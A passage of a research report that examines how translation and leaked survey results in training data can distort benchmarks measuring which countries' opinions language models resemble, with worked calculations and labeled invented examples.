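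Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that the answer depends on the language. They tested three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine what ten random people would say about a topic, then compared the share of imagined people in favour with the share in the combined data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts, and the researchers checked the translations by hand.

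In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched the Dutch. In Danish, three of the six matched Americans better than Danes, and in Portuguese none matched Americans better than people in Portugal and Brazil. The prompts were not the survey's own items, so the comparison cannot show whether official wording would have changed these counts.

Such comparisons are also difficult because countries resemble one another. Rystrøm and colleagues correlated the countries' own answers across the topics, and most of the correlations were between 0.7 and 0.95. The models' correlations with any public were much lower, at most about 0.4. Suppose a model correlates at 0.4 with Danish opinion, Danish opinion correlates at 0.9 with American opinion, and the model has no other connection to American opinion. Its correlation with American opinion will then be about 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.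 A researcher would have to detect a gap of 0.04, even though the models' answers varied a good deal when the prompt changed. A few mistranslated topics could easily change which country the model appears to resemble more.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. Native speakers corrected Google's translations with the official versions at hand, so the final wording was a mixture of the two. Libovický also made the questions less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life", so even the English wording differed from the questions survey respondents had answered.

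Libovický compared models' answers with those of people in six countries and tested whether they were closer when the prompt was in the country's language. The correlations were mostly weak, and whether they were positive or negative varied by model and setting. Adding Iran and China to the four Western countries made the pattern somewhat clearer, which suggests that the three prompt languages distinguish Western publics from distant ones better than they distinguish Germans from Czechs.

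Other choices mattered far more. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering, its difference from Americans was 15% of the answer scale if Libovický averaged many answers, but 43% if the model always gave its most probable reply. By comparison, the typical difference between two countries' average answers ran from 9% for the United States and Britain to 26% for Germany and Iran. A researcher who changed both the language and the method of choosing replies would probably mistake the method's effect for a language effect.

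Answering in people's own language can help a model predict their opinions, as it did for Pew's Asian surveys, but it is not a reliable substitute for naming the country.

### How many bad translations it takes to reverse a finding

In these tests, a new translation mostly changed individual estimates but not the direction of the main findings, except where rankings were close. None of the researchers gave the same model the English version, an official translation and a machine translation of a population survey, so nobody has directly tested whether translation changes which country a model most resembles.

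A rough calculation can show how likely that is. Suppose each badly translated item shifts a model's lead towards one country by 0.3, and all the errors favour the same country. The number of bad items needed to cancel a lead is then

lead × number of items ÷ 0.3.

Here is the result for three leads from earlier in this report. The last column applies the rate at which Levy Yeyati and colleagues flagged statements in the official Spanish version, which was 10 out of 62:

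| Lead | Size | Items | Bad items needed | Bad items expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden over Bulgaria, ten models | 0.09 | 47 | 14 | 8 |
| United States over Egypt, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.111 | 144 | 53 | 23 |
| United States over Chile, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.002 | 144 | 1 | 23 |

Translation errors are unlikely to reverse the two large leads, even in the extreme case where they all shift the results in the same direction. A single mistranslated question could reverse the lead over Chile. Errors may be more common in languages with fewer professional translators than Spanish, but the error rate would have to roughly double before it could reverse the large leads.

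Batteries are a greater danger, because one mistake in a shared stem or answer scale affects every item. At least 17 of Kazemi and colleagues' 94 questions ask how much confidence people have in an institution, with the same answer options. If a translator made "quite a lot" sound too strong, and that changed a model's lead by 0.1 on each of the 17, the overall lead would change by 17 × 0.1 ÷ 94 = 0.018. A native speaker who can check only part of a questionnaire should therefore start with the answer scales.

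## Published survey results in the training data

Survey organisations publish their results, and language models learn from published text. A model could therefore give the same percentages as the Turkish public because its training data contained a table of Turkish answers. That match would be weak evidence that the model's opinions resemble those of Turkish people, even if the set of questions were well chosen, complete and perfectly translated.

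### What can leak

Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, describe research that separates text leakage, where the training data contain a test's questions, from label leakage, where they contain its answers. For an opinion survey, the "answers" are the results, and these can reach a model in several forms:

| What the training data contain | What a model could learn | Likely effect on a similarity score |
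|---|---|---|
| The wording of the questions | That the question exists, and its options | Small, because there are no results to copy |
| Toplines and news reports of them | The share of people who chose an option, often for a single country | Large for the items and countries covered |
| Individual-level data | Long rows of coded answers, one row per respondent | Small for a country's percentages, which the model would have to count up from thousands of rows |
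| The benchmark's own files | Each question next to the percentages for every country | Large for every country in the file |

Benchmark files are a danger mainly for newer models. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested could have learned from Pew's reports, but not from GlobalOpinionQA, which did not exist when Anthropic trained the model. The file has since been available on a public website, so developers of later models may have collected it as training data.

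### Recall, knowledge and opinion

A model can match a public's answers because it reproduces the published result from its training data, because it estimates the result well from other information about the country, or because its own answers happen to split the same way. The prompt determines which of these affects the score.

Suppose that 55% of people in a country answer "yes" to a question and 45% answer "no". With two options, the Wasserstein similarity is 1 minus the gap between the model's share of "yes" and the public's. Here are three invented models:

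| | "Yes" by default | Similarity | "Yes" when the prompt names the country | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the topline | 95% | 0.60 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Knows the country fairly well | 95% | 0.60 | 65% | 0.90 |
| Gives answers split like the public's | 55% | 1.00 | 80% | 0.75 |

Under country prompting, memorizing a survey's topline results directly raises a model's score, because the prompt calls for exactly those results. Under default prompting, the model gives its own answer instead, so it scores the same as a model that was never trained on the survey.

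Leakage can still matter under default prompting if the model reproduces a particular public's survey results. This is most likely when researchers ask the model to give a percentage for each option without saying whose answers they want, as Kambhatla and colleagues did in one of their tests. The model may then reproduce the figures that appear most often in its training data, which are probably American.

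How much published results could help a model also depends on the form of the answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) uses political questions from a 2022 American survey and asks GPT-4o mini either to answer as a single member of a group or to give the percentages for the whole group. The paper acknowledges that summaries of the survey may have been in the training data. Such a summary would help most when the model is asked for percentages, because a model that must pick one option can use remembered percentages only to work out which option is the most popular.

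### Why leakage can look like cultural closeness

Results from some countries appear in far more text than results from others. Suppose a model would have a similarity of 0.70 to both the United States and Kenya without any recall. It remembers the American results for 40% of the items and the Kenyan results for 5%, and it matches those perfectly. Its scores under country prompting are then

United States: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82

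Kenya: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.715.

The difference of about 0.1 is larger than the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria in the European Social Survey study. A researcher could conclude that the model is better at estimating Americans' opinions than Kenyans', though it estimates both equally well when it has no published result to copy. Countries whose languages have a large share of the web probably have more published polls, so leakage might also explain part of the link between accuracy and a language's share.

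Researchers who use models to simulate people recognised the problem early. In *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) wrote that a simulated experiment should use no earlier data from that experiment, because the model might just repeat them. They admitted that this is hard to enforce when someone else trained the model.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, worked out when leakage biases a result. The key quantity compares the chance that a text was in the training data, once we know a researcher picked it for a test, with the chance for texts in general:

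P(in training data, given that it is in the test) ÷ P(in training data) − 1.

A benchmark overstates how well a model predicts survey results if the model does better on questions whose results it has seen, and those questions make up a larger share of the benchmark than of all the questions it is supposed to represent. Suppose the training data contain the results for 60% of the benchmark's items but only 10% of all the questions. The relative difference between these shares is 0.60 ÷ 0.10 − 1 = 5. If the model's similarity is 0.95 on items with leaked results and 0.75 on the others, its benchmark score is 0.87, while its average over all the questions would be 0.77.

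The bias is avoided if the test questions are no more likely than other questions to have leaked into the training data, or if the model does no better on the leaked ones. Survey benchmarks will usually fail the first condition, because researchers can score a model only on questions that have survey results, and most of those results are public.

### Asking for the published figures

The simplest test is to ask a model what the survey found. The model's own account of what it has seen is poor evidence, though. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether it agreed that free markets benefit most people, despite the gap between rich and poor. By default, the model mostly agreed. When the prompt named Turkey, it mostly disagreed, and it explained the answer as "based on surveys and opinions I have seen from Turkish citizens". But a majority of the Turkish respondents had agreed, as the model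 did by default.

The model wrote its explanation after giving its answer, so the mention of surveys may be only a plausible justification. The explanation also doesn't prove that Turkish results were missing from the training data. The model may have seen surveys about inequality or unemployment, which it also mentioned, and drawn the wrong conclusion about free markets.

A model's denial that it recalls published results is equally hard to interpret. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the published results of two vaccine questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They asked ten times per question, and the models replied every time that they did not recall the results. Huang and Lee point out that the models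 could still have seen the individual-level data.

The models' predictions in the same study give some support to the denials. When asked to predict the answers of 340 respondents individually, the models predicted that between 5% and 28% would have a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. The actual figure was 43%. However, a model that had learned the 43% figure would have had no obvious way to use it while predicting one person at a time.

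A better version of this test would prompt the model for exact figures on many items and count how often its answers are correct to the nearest percentage point. If a model's estimates made without recall are typically off by about 8 points in either direction, it would match the exact figure about 5% of the time by luck. If it matched 40 out of 100, recall would be the only reasonable explanation. A model that failed the test might still have memorized approximate figures, or might reproduce figures only when the prompt has the right wording.

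### Searching the training data

When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it for the survey. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for every sentence in a collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought. It counted a document as seen if the search found at least 100 matches, and 21% of the documents met that threshold.

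They then tested whether OLMo 2 behaved differently on documents it had seen in training and documents it had not. They gave it the first 20 sentences of 500 documents from each group and compared its continuations with the real ones. The average similarity was 0.301 for the documents it had seen and 0.278 for the others, a small difference that held up in several statistical tests. A model may therefore have a text in its training data without reproducing it, so a search of that data needs to be paired with a check like this one.

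An exact search would work less well for survey results, because a topline may appear in a table apart from the question, and a newspaper may report 59% as "six in ten Turks". Finding a question's wording in the training data would not prove that the results were there too.

OLMo 2 would still be a good model to check first, because Kambhatla and colleagues found its answers unexpectedly close to those in the World Values Survey. They compared versions of the model from different stages of training and suspect that the later stages, which teach it to follow instructions, used data closer to the opinions of the people surveyed. The finding rests on about four questions, so there may be nothing to explain. The study did not report a search of the training data for the survey's results, but the data are public, so others could search them.

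For most commercial models, outsiders cannot search the data and have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the model finds a text unusually predictable. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how well such methods work. They used a pair of models with 8 billion parameters that had the same training, except that the training data of one also included test questions from ordinary benchmarks, repeated up to 256 times. The researchers then calculated how often each method gave a higher score to a question that had been in the training data than to one that had not. Guessing would be right half the time:

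| Copies of the question in the training data | How often the methods ranked the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% to 56% |
| 16 | 66% to 79% |
| 64 or 256 | 98% to 100% |

A headline figure that hundreds of websites repeated might therefore be detectable, but a number that appeared only in one table of one report would not be. Such a number is probably also less likely to affect a model's answers.

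Even if researchers identify the leaked items perfectly, dropping them may not give the right score. Wei and colleagues found that dropping them works if they are a random selection, but not if they are harder or easier than the rest. Newspapers tend to report surprising results, which are the hardest to guess. If researchers drop those items, the remaining ones are easier than the original set, and the score stays too high.

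Wei and colleagues propose a method that only a model's developers could use. They would randomly select a few test items, add each to the training data a known number of times, and hold back others. Comparing the two groups shows how strongly each sign indicates memorization, and about ten examples can be enough.

### Rewording the items

A model that has memorized a survey question and its result might not recall the result when the question is reworded. Cheng and colleagues describe several benchmarks whose developers therefore rephrased old questions or wrote new ones of the same kind.

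This test suits mathematics better than opinion surveys. If a math problem keeps the same solution after rewording, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model remembered the original. Rewording a survey question may change how people would answer it, so the old percentages may no longer apply. Models' answers also shift with the wording even when there is nothing to remember, as they did with paraphrases of the Political Compass.

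A steady score doesn't rule out leakage either, because a model may have learned the result from a news story that never used the official wording. According to Cheng and colleagues, some researchers also count paraphrases and translations of a test as leakage. A Turkish newspaper's report of a Pew result, written in Turkish, could help a model answer the English item.

Researchers could test for recall by rewording two sets of items, one with widely reported results and one with obscure results. General sensitivity to wording should affect both sets about equally. If the score fell much further on the widely reported items, recall would be a plausible explanation.

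### Results that came out after the training

A model cannot have memorized a survey that took place after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. To guard against leakage, *Survey Response Generation* (2025) therefore simulates votes in the German election of 2025 as well as that of 2017, which may well be in the training data. The Llama 3 models and OLMo's training data came out before interviews for the 2025 election survey began, and the Qwen models came out shortly afterwards.

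Another approach is to record the predictions before the survey results are published. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) uses forecasts that 11 model configurations made daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign, including forecasts of how voters would answer the exit polls. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) takes the weaker precaution of using General Social Survey waves from 2016 to 2024 instead of older ones. It calls this only a partial safeguard, since a recent survey can still be older than the model.

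Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They tested 16 models on 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and on 250 questions from newer polls. Nine pollsters conducted the newer polls in nine countries in October and early November 2026, after all the models had been trained. The prompt described the population and asked what percentage chose each option. The models could not search the web.

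Bang and colleagues express accuracy as a number of respondents. A model is worth r respondents if its squared error is, on average, the same as that of a poll of r random people. When opinion is split 60/40, a poll of r people has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ r), which is 4.9 percentage points for 100 people. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on the older questions, with the typical error of a poll of that size:

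| Questions | Worth in respondents | Typical error on a 60/40 question |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (21 questions) | 345 | 2.6 points |
| Each of the other six older programmes | 13 to 79 | 5.5 to 13.6 points |
| All 961 older questions | 23 | 10.2 points |
| New weekly polls of Americans (246 questions) | 31 | 8.8 points |

The General Social Survey stands out. Fable did 11 times as well on it as on new polls of the same country, and Bang and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the results. A rough calculation shows how much recall this would take. Suppose that without any recall, Fable would have been worth 79 respondents on these questions, as many as on the next-best programme. If it recalled a share of the results perfectly, its average squared error would fall by that share, so the share would have to be

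1 − 79 ÷ 345 = 0.77,

or about 16 of the 21 questions. That is possible for such a heavily studied survey. But 21 questions are few, and the survey has repeated many of its questions for decades. A model that had picked up the long-term trends could predict them well without remembering any one year's figures.

For surveys in general, the comparison of old and new questions shows no sign of leakage. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on the older questions and 7 to 49 on the new polls. If leakage were widespread, they should have done worse on the new polls. Bang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new polls coming mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model is more accurate. This regional difference could easily hide a moderate amount of leakage.

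The models ranked almost the same on old and new questions, with a correlation of 0.98, so leakage does not explain why some models predict opinion better than others. The test did not measure whether the ranking of countries also stays the same, and claims about whom a model resembles depend on that ranking.

Bang and colleagues also found a weakness in tests with new polls: pollsters often repeat their questions, and 44 of the weekly questions came up again within five weeks. The earlier result alone predicted the later one as accurately as a poll of 286 respondents would, while the models without that result were as accurate as a poll of 18 to 86. When Fable had the earlier result in its prompt, it adjusted that result by less than one percentage point on average and predicted the later one more accurately than the earlier result alone did. A model that remembered last year's topline could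 likewise do very well on this year's poll. Opinion changes more in a year than in two weeks, but a clean test still needs questions that have not been asked before.

### An invented test for two countries

To find out whether leakage makes a model look closer to a well-reported country, a researcher could compare two countries on the same items, before and after the cutoff. Suppose country prompting gives these similarities:

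| | Items from before the cutoff | New items from after the cutoff | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-reported country | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Little-reported country | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Lead of the well-reported country | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If the new items are harder, both countries' scores should fall, and the drop for the little-reported country shows by how much. The well-reported country's score fell by 0.07 more than that, so on this reading more than half of its original lead came from remembered results. If instead the new items are equally difficult apart from the effect of memory, and the model matches remembered items perfectly, it recalled about 0.08 ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 31% of the old results for the well-reported country and about 3% for the other.

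The number of items also matters. If the lead varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.155, and there are 100 independent items in each period, the excess drop has a standard error of 0.155 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.022. A drop of 0.07 is then unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 items in each period, the standard error would be 0.049, and the same drop could plausibly be due to chance.

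However, the model may have done worse because opinion in the well-reported country changed. A war or a change of government could change people's answers, and a model trained before then would still reflect the old opinions. Its score would fall even if its training data had contained no toplines.

Questions asked in both periods can show how large this effect might be. If a model's answers stay fixed, their similarity to the public's answers on the Wasserstein measure cannot fall by more than the public's answers moved. If Americans' answers to the repeated questions moved by 0.03 on average, changing opinion could explain at most 0.03 of the 0.08 drop, and if they moved by 0.08 or more, it could explain all of it. The estimate applies to the new questions only if opinion on those subjects changed at a similar rate.

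A survey organisation could remove the problem by withholding the results for a randomly chosen half of its items for a year or two. The same people would answer both halves at the same time, so a change in opinion could not explain why a model trained in the meantime did better on the published half.

Research on experiments has already used unpublished results to check for memorization. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 Americans. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have memorized. The *Nature* version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and many of the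 studies were published after GPT-4's training cutoff.

This is good evidence that a model can predict how Americans respond without having seen the results. It is weaker evidence about similarity scores, because they depend on the percentage of people who give each answer, while an experimental effect is a difference between two groups of participants. If a message raises agreement from 40% to 45% and the model predicts a rise from 60% to 65%, it gets the effect exactly right but both percentages wrong by 20 points.

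### Whether poor predictions rule out leakage

In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) described real voters to GPT-4o and several small open models and asked how each person had voted in the 2017 German election. Added together, the predictions were far from the true totals, with too many votes for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke and too few non-voters. The election results are widely available online, so a model that had memorized them would be expected to reproduce them. Holtdirk and colleagues therefore take the errors as indirect evidence against strong contamination.

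The argument works against a simple kind of leakage, in which a model repeats the published totals. It is only weak evidence that the models hadn't memorized the totals, because the task gave them little chance to use that information. GPT-4o could have memorized the election result to a decimal place and still mispredict how a 40-year-old Catholic in Bavaria voted. Asking it for the national vote shares would be a fairer test of recall. Holtdirk and colleagues accept that the models may have benefited indirectly from their training data, and they recommend repeating the study with elections held after the training cutoff.

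There is little direct evidence on Pew and World Values Survey items. The best comes from Bang and colleagues, who asked models for percentages. On GlobalOpinionQA, which combines the two sources, their best model's estimates were only about as accurate as a random sample of 13 to 17 respondents, which means a typical error of 12 to 14 points on a 60/40 question. A model that had memorized most of the published percentages would have done far better, so wholesale leakage of this benchmark looks unlikely even for one of the strongest models of late 2026.

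Partial leakage is harder to exclude, because a few large errors dominate the average. Suppose a model is as accurate as a sample of 8 respondents on items it has never seen, and has perfectly memorized the results of half the items. This halves its average squared error, making it as accurate as 16 respondents overall. That is still poor for a model that has memorized half the answers, and it falls within the range that Bang and colleagues found. If most of the memorized results came from the United States and Western Europe, the model would seem much closer to those countries than it was. To check this, researchers would have to report accuracy by country on items from before and after the cutoff.
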